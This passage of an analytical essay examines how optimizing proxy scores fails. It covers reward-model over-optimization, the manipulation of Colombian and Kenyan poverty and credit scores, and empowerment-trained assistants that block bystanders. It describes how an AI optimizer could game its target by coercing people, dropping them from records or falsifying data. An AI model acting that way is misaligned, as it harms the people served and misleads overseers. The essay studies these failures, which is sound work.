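where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence budget, a limit on how far the optimized model may move from the original (*K* corresponds to *d*² in the earlier formula). This fits their results closely, explaining 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

More data therefore helps only a little. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable improvement by about a quarter. The formula also implies that the optimization budget *K* should grow in step with log *M*. A larger budget risks over-optimization, and a smaller one wastes some of the data. For comparison, choosing the best of 1,000 answers uses a *K* of about 6, and choosing the best of 60,000 uses about 10.

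According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the problem persists when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and when they only select among finished answers. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10 rounds to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10.

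In these experiments, the gold model defines what is good, so the results show how badly a proxy can miss a fully known target, but not what happens to values the gold model leaves out. For capabilities, leaving values out of the gold model is probably the more important problem.

### Using several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. Suppose one model's errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers. Then, on average, half of any advantage in its score reflects better quality. If four such models make independent errors, the share for their average score is 80 per cent. If half of each model's error variance is common to all four, the share is 62 per cent, and adding more models cannot raise it above two thirds.

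Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which combining reward models, or penalizing answers whose scores were uncertain, reduced over-optimization. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for the benefit. It also finds that the effect of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as developers relax the penalty for moving away from the original model, so developers still need that penalty when they combine reward models.

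The evidence is less favourable for using disagreement between models to decide where to collect more data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Gleave and Irving tried this in 2022 and did no better than picking answers at random. The paper also doesn't claim that a simple average is the best way to combine models.

Using a group of models doesn't help with a capability that all of them omit. If none of them scores affiliation, a plan without any can still get a high score from every model, and the matching scores may make the designer more confident in the plan.

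### Stopping early and optimizing less

In the ten-capability example, a planner that stopped after spending the idle money would reach a true total of 31.6 instead of 28.3. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on drift had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

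It is hard to know when to stop optimizing, because the score keeps rising. Neth suggests that people stop when they notice life getting worse, then build a better score and start again. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is getting better or worse, not a measurement of everything that matters. But harm can take years to appear, and a drought or a recession can make life worse even while the programme is helping.

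*Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes a more precise signal: the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a recent stretch of training. It is close to 1 while the proxy works and falls towards 0 or below as the proxy fails. Computing it requires the true reward, which a government doesn't have for capabilities. The nearest substitute might be to interview a small sample of people in depth about practical reason and affiliation, and keep their answers out of the score. Officials who wanted their programme to continue would then have a reason to influence the interviews.

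A designer can also weaken the optimization from the start. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the top tenth of ordinary plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If ordinary plans do an average of 1 unit of hidden harm, plans in the top tenth can average at most 10 units, even if they do all of the harm, but the single highest-scoring plan could do more than that.

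*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, Goldilocks' law. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe if it maximizes a score that contains too little information about people's true values. But for any amount of information, however small, some score containing that much lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the present. The proof doesn't show how to find that score or how tight the constraint must be. Weak optimization also tends to miss exceptional plans, because they are rare. A planner choosing at random from the top tenth of ordinary budgets would probably have missed Kerala's combination of school meals and flexible hours.

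## Poverty scores in Colombia and Kenya: judging capabilities by what people are seen to do

Even a score that covered all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities would have to measure most of them indirectly. Nobody can observe the options a person has but doesn't take, so surveys record functionings and analysts infer capabilities from them. Nussbaum does this herself when she concludes from high political participation in the Indian state of Gujarat that the state has extended political capabilities to everyone. She remarks that "it seems hard to do otherwise empirically", although someone may be fully able to vote and choose not to.

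The inference is weak even in her own example. She distinguishes internal capabilities, such as political knowledge and confidence, from combined capabilities, which are internal capabilities plus circumstances in which a person can use them. In her view, Gujarat has done much less well at giving poor people, women and religious minorities the education, information and confidence they need for politics. High participation therefore can't show that these groups have the combined capability.

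Chamberlain (2021), in *The Capabilities Approach to Well-being*, calls a measure "off-target" if there is good reason to think it doesn't measure capabilities as Sen and Nussbaum describe them. Chamberlain is referring to measures that trade different capabilities off against each other or ignore what people value, but thinks they can still be rough guides for limited purposes. The same seems true of measures that rely on functionings. For example, voter turnout is a reasonable guide to who can vote, as long as nobody is trying to raise turnout.

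### Four routes to the same turnout

Suppose a district has 1,000 adults, all registered to vote. Only 800 of them can get to a polling station, and 640 of those vote, so turnout is 64 per cent of registered voters. A planning system whose target is turnout could reach 80 per cent in any of these ways:

| | Turnout | Adults able to vote | Adults free to vote or stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 64% | 800 | 800 |
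| Open polling stations within everyone's reach | 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fine people who don't vote | 80% | 800 | 0 |
| Remove the 200 who can't get there from the register | 80% | 800 | 800 |
| Report 160 votes that nobody cast | 80% | 800 | 800 |

In the first row after "Now", people who gain a polling station are assumed to vote at the same rate as everyone else. The fine is assumed to be large enough that everyone who can vote does. Only the new polling stations give anyone a capability. The fine pushes people to use an option they already had, the shorter register selects people who are likely to vote anyway, and the invented votes falsify the record. A system that measures only turnout has no reason to prefer the polling stations, which probably cost the most.

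The fine is the hardest case to judge, since several democracies require people to vote. Such a law could indirectly widen the capability to vote if a government opened more polling stations because it was embarrassed to fine people who had no way to vote. In the example, the 200 who can't get to a polling station would be fined for lacking the capability. Nussbaum sets her thresholds for capabilities and explicitly rejects "coerced functioning" as the goal. The philosopher Richard Arneson disagrees about health. He thinks government should get people to live healthily. Someone who accepts this view, which Nussbaum and Sen reject, would count a rise in healthy behaviour as success even if people had little choice about it.

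### Colombia's eligibility line

Colombia's poverty score shows that changing the record is a practical danger. In the early 1990s the government set up Sisbén to decide who could receive social benefits. It used a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a family is from facts about its home and members. The score combined answers to about 24 questions on utilities, housing, education, earnings and household make-up, and ran from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidized health insurance and, after 2002, for many other programmes. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality conducted its own interviews and processed the answers.

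In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. In the early years, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency gave local officials the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more people had scores just below the eligibility cutoff than just above it, and this gap grew.

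The timing is suggestive, but Camacho and Conover also tested innocent explanations. They applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no benefits to gain from their answers, and found no jump at 47. The formula doesn't give unusually many combinations of answers a score just below the line. The 1999 recession could have made families poorer, but it would not have made their scores cluster at a single number. Municipalities had not shifted their interviews to poorer neighbourhoods either.

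When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the original scores. This suggests that people had usually falsified the answers rather than the final scores. They also looked for families whose answers were nearly identical to those of another family in the same municipality and month. In the places and months where this was most common, they found about 415,000 people with suspicious answers. Of these, 97 per cent were below the line, compared with about half of those in the 1993 household survey. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, with the same supervisor and data-entry clerk, and all of them scored 31.

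Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people, in a country of some 40 million, had their scores changed, and that this cost about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so the evidence that manipulation happened is much stronger than the estimate of its size.

Camacho and Conover explain the jump at 47 as vote buying by mayors. The jump was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before an election. That pattern fits the explanation well but doesn't show who changed any particular form. They also leave open whether the manipulation was harmful overall. The formula may have been at fault if the people who gained were truly in need, but if they gained through political connections, they took resources from poorer families.

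### Paying people to look rich in Nairobi

A Kenyan experiment tested what happens when people change their behaviour rather than falsify a form. Many Kenyans borrow from lenders whose software sets credit limits based on how applicants use their phones, and some borrowers have learned what raises their limits. According to a Bloomberg report, one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

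For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that mimicked these lenders, and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to use it. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use. Participants had no reason to change their habits in some weeks, but in others the researchers paid them for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to find out how easily people could change it.

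Suppose someone usually makes *x*₀ calls a week and would find it increasingly inconvenient to depart from that number. If the cost of making *x* calls is ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)² and a rule pays *b* cents per call, she does best by making

*x* = *x*₀ + *b*/*c* calls.

The estimated *c* was about 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A payment of one cent per action would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week, but only two extra outgoing calls and about one extra incoming call.

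In the last phase, the researchers offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. A standard rule paid more for outgoing calls and incoming texts and deducted money for outgoing texts, because high earners had shown that pattern in the weeks without incentives. Based on the estimates of how hard it is to change each behavior, someone who knew this rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make about one more call, with no change in her income.

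If everyone made the same changes, the designer could adjust the rule by a constant. Errors arise because some people find it easier than others to change their behaviour. A person at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as one at the 10th. The alternative rule accounted for these differences and gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to change. It cut the deduction for outgoing texts by almost three quarters, gave no weight to incoming texts, and added a small deduction for evening texts, which people found harder to change.

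Participants were randomly assigned a rule, and only some saw how it worked. The figures below pool all the characteristics the app tried to guess. The error is the typical gap between what the rule paid people and what it would have paid based on their true characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Rule that anticipated manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, details secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
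| In use, details disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the details were disclosed, the new rule's error was 11 per cent smaller than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was not significant. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent. The new rule's error, when disclosed, was 9.3 per cent higher than the standard rule's when kept secret.

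The experiment shows that a designer can anticipate some manipulation, but not that phone use is a good measure of how people live. Even without incentives, the behaviours the researchers analysed explained less than 3 per cent of the differences in income, so a rule based on them can resist manipulation and still be of little help to a government in identifying who is poor. The researchers attribute the weak relationship partly to the small and fairly similar group of participants.

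Researchers have started to use such predictions for aid as well as credit. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Emily Aiken and others, which found that machine learning and phone data can improve the targeting of humanitarian assistance. Manipulation is probably less of a problem for a single emergency payment than for a programme that pays every month, which gives people time and a reason to learn the rule.

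### Mayors, phone owners and optimizers

In both countries, people gamed a score that its designers wanted to be accurate. An AI system whose target was a score of people's functionings would itself have a reason to game that score, so neither case shows how often such a system would coerce people, select them or falsify its data.

Colombia's mayors are the closest parallel, because their municipalities produced the data and they stood to gain from the results. An AI system that ran a benefits programme and also compiled its statistics would be in a similar position. In Colombia, knowing the formula seems to have mattered a great deal. Mayors had a reason to want votes throughout the period, but the jump at 47 appeared only after they learned how the score worked. An optimizer usually has access to its score from the start. It also pursues the score directly, while mayors cared about it only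 as a way to win votes and had to worry about newspapers and the law.

In the Kenyan experiment, the researchers paid people to make more calls. A planner whose target was the average income that the app predicts could raise this figure by paying everyone to do the same, without making anyone's work pay better. People can refuse such a payment, unlike a fine, though someone who badly needs the money may not feel free to.

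Systems can also steer people without their knowing it. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* models an online platform that uses AI to learn which products look better than they are, while users discover a product's true quality only slowly. If the misleading appeal fades quickly, AI makes users better off, but if it lasts, the platform can exploit it and leave users worse off. This is a theoretical result about shopping, but it applies naturally to a system scored on how many people take up a service. High take-up could mean that the service gives people a valuable option or that the system has learned to make the service look valuable.

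### Asking people and letting them refuse

The most direct fix is to ask people about their options. In the turnout example, two questions would distinguish the fine from the new polling stations: "Could you vote if you wanted to?" and "Could you stay at home without being punished?" After the fine, 800 people would answer yes to the first question, but none of them would answer yes to the second.

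Asking about one option at a time doesn't reveal that a single parent can work or look after her children but can't do both. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs and 968 larger combinations, so a survey could ask about only a few. People may also misjudge options they have never tried. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and the staff of a Kenyan research centre, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different phone behaviours. The correlation between the costs implied by their answers and the measured costs was only 0.30. In simulations, using these rough answers still improved one of two decision rules and made the other barely worse.

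Answers are also easy to change once benefits depend on them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, cites an Indonesian study in which officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent, apparently to seem less wealthy. A family that expects a benefit for having few options has a similar reason to understate its options, while an official whose programme depends on good results has a reason to overstate them.

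People's behaviour is harder to fake when they are free to refuse. A government could choose a few districts at random and suspend the fine for not voting there. If turnout in those districts fell from 80 to 64 per cent, the 16-point drop would show roughly how many people had voted only because of the fine. The weeks without payments in the Kenyan study similarly showed how people used their phones when nobody was paying them to change.

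Refusals and exits work better as a check than as part of the target. A system that scored higher when fewer people left a programme could make leaving difficult, and one that scored higher when more people left could make the programme unpleasant. A low exit rate is also ambiguous. Parents who never turn down a free school meal may like it or may have nothing else to feed their children, and the only way to tell would be to offer them a better alternative.

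### Audits and indicators that are hard to fake

Camacho and Conover's work is a kind of audit, and it succeeded largely because they could compare the scores with independent household surveys. Comparing distributions can show that manipulation is common, but it can't identify which families' answers are false. Even if all 415,000 suspicious records were fraudulent, they would account for only about one in seven of the three million people whose scores Camacho and Conover think someone changed.

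Local scrutiny may help deter fraud. The jump at 47 was slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organizations or higher newspaper circulation, though such places may differ in other ways. Colombia responded to the manipulation with a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, along with limits on interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that found individuals manipulating the new version too.

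Designers can also choose indicators that are hard to fake. The Kenyan researchers compared their approach with dropping the behaviours that are easiest to change, and found that dropping them discards useful information. In their data, a phone's average battery level was one of the better predictors but also easy to manipulate. Reducing the weight of such an indicator is better than removing it.

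An indicator can be very hard to fake and still be irrelevant. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* lists the estimated cost of changing more than 60 behaviours. The highest cost was for the share of time a person spent within half a kilometre of the research centre's office, which is no evidence of their capabilities. Costs can also change. If an app sent messages automatically, texting would become even easier to manipulate, and the designer would have to estimate the costs again.

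The most useful indicators of a capability may be ones that people can improve only by gaining the capability. One example in the 2020 paper is an exam that leads students to study and so to learn. A reading test is a better indicator than a count of enrolled pupils because a school can raise its scores by teaching children to read, which is the purpose of the target. Test results still need audits, since teachers can give pupils the answers or change their marks. This approach also works less well for choices like voting or worship, where a higher number may mean only that people are under more pressure.

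### Can the public check a capability measure?

A common objection is that capability measures are too complex for the public to verify. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, describes this as a conflict between two requirements. A measure of justice should be sensitive to differences between people, such as disabilities, and it should be public, so that everyone can understand it and check the facts behind it. Philosophers who prefer to measure resources, such as income and legal rights, think a capability measure can't do both. They say it needs a great deal of information, some of it private, and that comparisons between people become unclear because the measure's meaning varies with their circumstances.

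Defenders of capabilities agree that a measure must be public, but argue that capability measures can meet this requirement. They also argue that resource measures meet it only by leaving out too much. If two people have the same income and one has an expensive disability, anyone can verify that their incomes are equal, but the comparison hides how much worse off the person with the disability is. Lundgard proposes developing capability measures through a participatory and democratic process, which could at least make public which capabilities were chosen and why. The process would not by itself verify what a particular person can do.

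Colombia's score complicates the objection, because officials can know a formula without being able to check the answers that go into it. The score used ordinary facts about homes and schooling, and officials knew exactly how it worked, yet millions of its results were probably false. Publishing a simple formula made manipulation easier because too few people were checking the answers. The Kenyan experiment suggests that publishing a formula makes its results less accurate, but that a designer who expects manipulation can reduce the loss of accuracy.

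The objection is also less serious for institutions than for individuals. Anyone can measure the distance to a polling station, read the law on fines for not voting, or test whether a wheelchair fits through the door. We can learn a good deal from these facts about what people can do, without asking what they privately want. It is much harder to verify whether a particular woman has the confidence to vote against her husband's wishes, and collecting enough data to find out could threaten her privacy. A public measure is therefore more realistic for judging whether a government has made an option available than for deciding which individuals have it.

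## An assistant trained to widen one person's options

Survey researchers have to infer what people could do from what they do. In a simulation, a program can instead try every action open to a person and record where each one leads. Researchers have used this idea to build empowerment, a single-number measure of a person's options, and have trained AI assistants to increase it. These assistants have done well in experiments with one person, but when a second person shares the space, they often reduce the second person's options.

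### Options measured in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, treat the world as a communication channel. An agent puts in an action, and a later state comes out. Empowerment is the most information this channel can carry:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is the action (or sequence of actions), *S* is the state that follows, and *I* is the number of bits that someone who sees only the state learns, on average, about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions.

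*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), by the same researchers, explains that if every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose a person on a board of squares can stay put or step in any of four directions. In the open, she can reach five squares, so her empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, she can reach three, which gives 1.58 bits. With boxes on every side, she can only stay put, which gives 0 bits. Empowerment also falls when results are unreliable. A lift with two buttons gives her 1 bit if it always goes to the right floor, 0.53 bits if it goes to the wrong one a tenth of the time, and 0 bits if it picks a floor at random.

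Measuring options in bits is closer to Sen's idea of capability than the poverty indices are. A person who fasts can eat or not eat, so she has two options, or 1 bit, while a starving person has one option, or 0 bits. A single parent who can either hold a job or look after her children also has 1 bit. Childcare that lets her do both adds a third option, which raises this to 1.58 bits.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates two versions of the measure that researchers sometimes conflate. Potential empowerment is the maximum defined above. Effective empowerment is the information that an agent's actual behaviour carries. A hiker where eight trails meet has 3 bits of potential empowerment, but if she always takes the same trail, her effective empowerment is 0. The effective version is therefore closer to a functioning than to a capability. Many assistants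 still use it, or a rough estimate, because the maximum is hard to compute outside small simulations.

### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant that guesses a person's goal can guess wrong and then get in her way. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding the assistant for her empowerment instead, so that it can help without knowing her goal. In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. When the robot considered two possible goals, one of them correct, she always reached her goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When the correct goal was missing from the robot's list, she succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, because the robot sometimes put a block on top of her goal. With a robot that maximized her empowerment, she always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps.

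Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot. Participants succeeded 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that received a small extra reward for a rough proxy for empowerment. When the extra reward was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, presumably because a craft can reach more future states from the air than from the ground.

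*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) used neural networks to estimate effective empowerment in more complex settings. Its assistant was tested in a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, alongside a program that imitated human players. It scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for Du's method. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) then adapted the idea to language models that help programmers. Its assistant writes the predictable code and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time.

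### A bystander on the grid

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies how an assistant that works for one person affects other people. Its simulations place a user, her assistant and a bystander on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal, whatever the other does, so they are not competing for a prize. The layouts are random, except that boxes always surround the user at the start so that she needs help.

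The researchers trained one kind of assistant to raise the user's empowerment. They estimated this as how much information her next move gives about where she will be after three steps, if everyone otherwise moves at random. They trained another kind to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither received a reward for the bystander's options.

After training, they compared each assistant with a reference assistant that acts at random:

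loss = bystander's empowerment with the random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant,

where both terms add up the bystander's empowerment over time, with later steps counting for less. If the loss is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Whether a bystander's situation counts as a loss depends on the choice of reference. In one layout she starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learns to leave the box there. This counts as a loss because the reference is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees her. Someone who thinks that an assistant owes bystanders only non-interference would not count it.

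### Where the losses occurred

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
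| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates range from 27 to 96 per cent overall, but the 96 per cent is for an assistant that infers goals. The empowerment assistant's rates range from 27 to 56 per cent and are lower in every row, although the difference is statistically significant only in the last two. The results are therefore less damaging to empowerment than the paper's title suggests. They also come from layouts where the user starts out trapped, so they don't show how often a household robot would cause such a loss.

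Giving the assistant more abilities did not consistently increase harm to the bystander. Among assistants trained on empowerment, the rate of harm fell significantly, from 56 to 31 per cent, when the assistant could move any box from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and so harms the bystander by accident less often. The power to freeze people had opposite effects on assistants trained on empowerment and those pursuing an inferred goal. They attribute this to the goal-pursuing assistant treating the bystander's movements as interference to be removed, while the empowerment estimate already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

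The assistants also got in the bystander's way without freezing her. One that could push boxes but not pull them moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. On a hand-built grid, the assistant blocked the bystander's hallway with a box under all four scores for the user's options, including a count of the states the user could reach. The problem therefore doesn't depend on one way of estimating empowerment.

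Yang and colleagues also prove when a loss must occur. A trade-off move raises the user's future empowerment and costs the bystander at least *δ*. Let *η* be how many more such moves the trained assistant makes than the reference does, with later moves counting for less, and let *ε* be the most that everything else it does differently can give back to the bystander. Then

loss ≥ *ηδ* − *ε*.

If four extra trade-off moves each lose 0.5 bits and at most 1 bit is regained, the net loss is at least 1 bit. This is mostly arithmetic, and it doesn't predict how often training will produce such moves. But it shows that the loss depends on what the assistant learns to choose as well as on the layout. This fits the last row of the table, where the same layouts gave 27 per cent with one objective and 96 per cent with the other.

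### A count that ignores what people value

A capability must be something a person may value, but an option counts toward empowerment without meeting that condition. The single parent's three options give her 1.58 bits of empowerment whether the third is to have a job and care for her children or to do neither.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximizing a person's options keeps her from reaching any of her goals. A robot can give her either of two control panels for three steps. The first has seven switches that affect nothing she cares about, and it blocks all four of her possible goals. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second panel lets her reach any one of the four goals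 at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore gives her the first panel. It would make the same choice if it counted only final states, because the first panel would provide 6 bits and the second 2.3.

Defenders of the measure can cite proofs connecting empowerment with reward. Myers and colleagues showed that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward, and Ji and colleagues proved a similar result for potential empowerment. Both results assume that no state is more likely to matter to the person than any other. Ji and colleagues also proved that when rewards depend mainly on particular states, a position can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still be almost worthless. This case is the relevant one for anyone who accepts Nussbaum's list, which treats some opportunities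 as far more important than others.

The measure also contains hidden weights. If a program distinguishes 128 television channels but only two states of health, and the person controls both, television contributes 7 bits and health contributes 1. The designer sets a trade-off rate by deciding how finely to describe each part of life, much as UNDP does when it chooses the bounds of its scales.

Another problem is that many valuable choices close off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer places to go on holiday after having a child. They don't want assistants to stand in the way of such choices, but an assistant that only maximized the family's future options would have a reason to. The hovering copilot made a similar mistake. The measure also doesn't account for whether people know what their actions will do. A lift with its two buttons swapped still provides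 1 bit, but someone who doesn't know about the swap always ends up on the wrong floor.

### Adding the bystander to the score

The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the other 48 per cent. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose and the user's fell, both significantly.

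Equal weights don't rule out trapping someone. Suppose an assistant has two plans:

| | User | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all the space around the user | 32 states, 5 bits | 1 state, 0 bits | 5 bits |
| Leave the bystander some room | 8 states, 3 bits | 2 states, 1 bit | 4 bits |

The joint assistant clears the space and traps the bystander. It would leave her some room only if her bits counted more than twice as much as the user's. Adding the two people's bits is equivalent to multiplying the numbers of states they can reach, and a trapped person can still reach one state, so trapping her doesn't reduce the product to zero. Nussbaum's principle that each person is an end rules out trading one person's options for another's in this way.

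Adding the bystander therefore helps, but much of the problem then becomes how to choose the weights, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth for that. More bystanders make the choice harder. With twenty bystanders weighted equally with the user, she would be one term among twenty-one, and the assistant would hardly be working for her in particular. It would also need to know what actions each of the twenty could take.

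A floor would avoid some of this. If the assistant maximized the user's empowerment on the condition that no bystander's fell below 1 bit, bystanders would keep some options regardless of the weights. Somebody would still have to set the floor, and Yang and colleagues didn't test one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a fair aggregate of power across people instead of a plain sum.

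### Small grids and predictable people

The simulated user and bystander follow a planned path to their goals and never change their approach. A real bystander could ask the robot to move, complain to its owner or push the box aside. The simulated losses are therefore probably larger than they would be among people who can object, though not everyone can. A patient in a hospital bed, for example, may have no more influence over a nurse's robot than the simulated bystander has.

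The three-step horizon could hide other losses. If the assistant closes a route that begins four steps away, the bystander's measured empowerment stays the same until she gets closer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have continuous movement, hidden information and longer interactions, which make empowerment harder to compute.

Du's study used human pilots and Ellis's used human programmers, but neither measured effects on anyone else. A shared codebase would be a good place to look for them, because an assistant that saves one programmer time can also change files her colleagues depend on.

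## A single objective built from human power

Adding up two people's bits of empowerment can still favour a plan that traps one of them. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes an objective that gives such a loss far more weight. It draws on Sen to define power as the ability to attain a wide range of goals that a person might have, and combines everyone's power, now and later, into one number for an AI system to keep high. Most of the formula follows from stated axioms, so a critic can trace an odd result back to the assumption behind it. The assumption that all goals count alike fits worst with the capabilities approach.

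### From goals to one number

A goal in this model is a set of states of the world, for example all those in which a woman has a job. The AI system, which the researchers call the robot, never guesses which goals people actually have. It works with a set of possible goals, a model of how the world changes, and a model of what each person would do if she had a given goal. The calculation has four steps:

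1. For each possible goal, find the chance that the person would attain it if she tried, and multiply by a factor γₕ for every step she has to wait. If γₕ is 0.9, a goal that she is certain to reach in three steps gets 0.9³, or 0.73. This number is the goal's attainability, *C*.
2. Raise each *C* to the power ζ, add up the results to get *X*, and take the logarithm. Her individual power in bits is *I* = log₂ *X*.
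3. Give each person a penalty of 1/*X*^ξ and add up the penalties. Everyone's power at that moment is *P* = −log₂(total penalty).
4. Combine the moments and the possible futures: *L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−η*P*))^ρ], where E is the average over futures and later moments count for less.

*X* works as an effective number of goals. With ζ at 2, someone who can be sure of attaining either of two goals has 1 + 1 = 2 effective goals, or 1 bit. Someone with an even chance at each of four goals has 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. If ζ were 1, both would have 1 bit, so the parameter expresses a preference for goals that people can rely on. (The paper also requires every state of the world to fulfil some possible goal, which keeps individual power from falling below zero. Several of its own examples drop this rule, as these two do.)

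As with empowerment, childcare raises the single parent's score from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, but only if the set of goals includes the combined goal of having a job and looking after her children. If these are only separate goals, her score is 1 bit with or without childcare and, like a checklist, doesn't reflect that childcare lets her do both.

The robot picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the long-term power expected after that action, so it doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. If two actions differ by 1 bit and β is 5, it picks the better one 32 times out of 33. If they differ by a tenth of a bit, it does so 59 per cent of the time. The robot maximizes softly because the score will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximization could drive those aspects to very bad levels. Soft maximization weakens the incentive to sacrifice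 them but doesn't remove it. At the same β, an action that gains 3 bits by sacrificing something the score omits is still about 33,000 times as likely as one that gains nothing.

### Which axioms force which form

The formula for individual power comes from seven axioms:

| Axioms | What they force |
|---|---|
| Only the attainabilities matter, not which goals they belong to; power rises with each of them; goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which gives more power; an impossible goal adds nothing | A sum with one term per goal, all of the same form |
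| Shifting attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Each term rises ever more steeply |
| Shrinking every attainability by the same factor never changes a ranking | Each term is *C*^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two independent parts of life adds up | The logarithm |

Similar axioms give a sum over people, and either of two further conditions is enough to fix its form. The first is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total. The second is that some losses are so serious that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Both conditions lead to the same formula, so a designer who accepts the other axioms and the first, mild condition also gets the second, much stronger one.

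The axioms also allow many formulas for attainability, and the researchers picked the simplest. For both time and uncertainty, the axioms allow formulas that favour an even spread of power, favour an uneven spread, or are neutral. The researchers chose to favour an even spread because they wanted a robot that avoids swings and risks.

The paper justifies setting ζ at 2 by symmetry. Someone who can choose any of *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of power, and if chance picks the outcome whatever she does, ζ = 2 gives her −log₂ *k*. This symmetry gives no moral reason to prefer 2 to 1.5 or 3, and it relies on the negative values that the paper's own rule about goals excludes.

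### A person's last bit of choice

The strongest protection in the proposal concerns someone who is about to lose her only choice. Suppose she and *k* other people each have 1 bit. Each has two effective goals and so a penalty of 1/2^ξ, which makes the total (*k* + 1)/2^ξ. If the robot takes away her choice, her penalty rises to 1. However much the others gain, their penalties stay above 0, so the new total is above 1. The change therefore makes the score worse whenever (*k* + 1)/2^ξ is at most 1, which means

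*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

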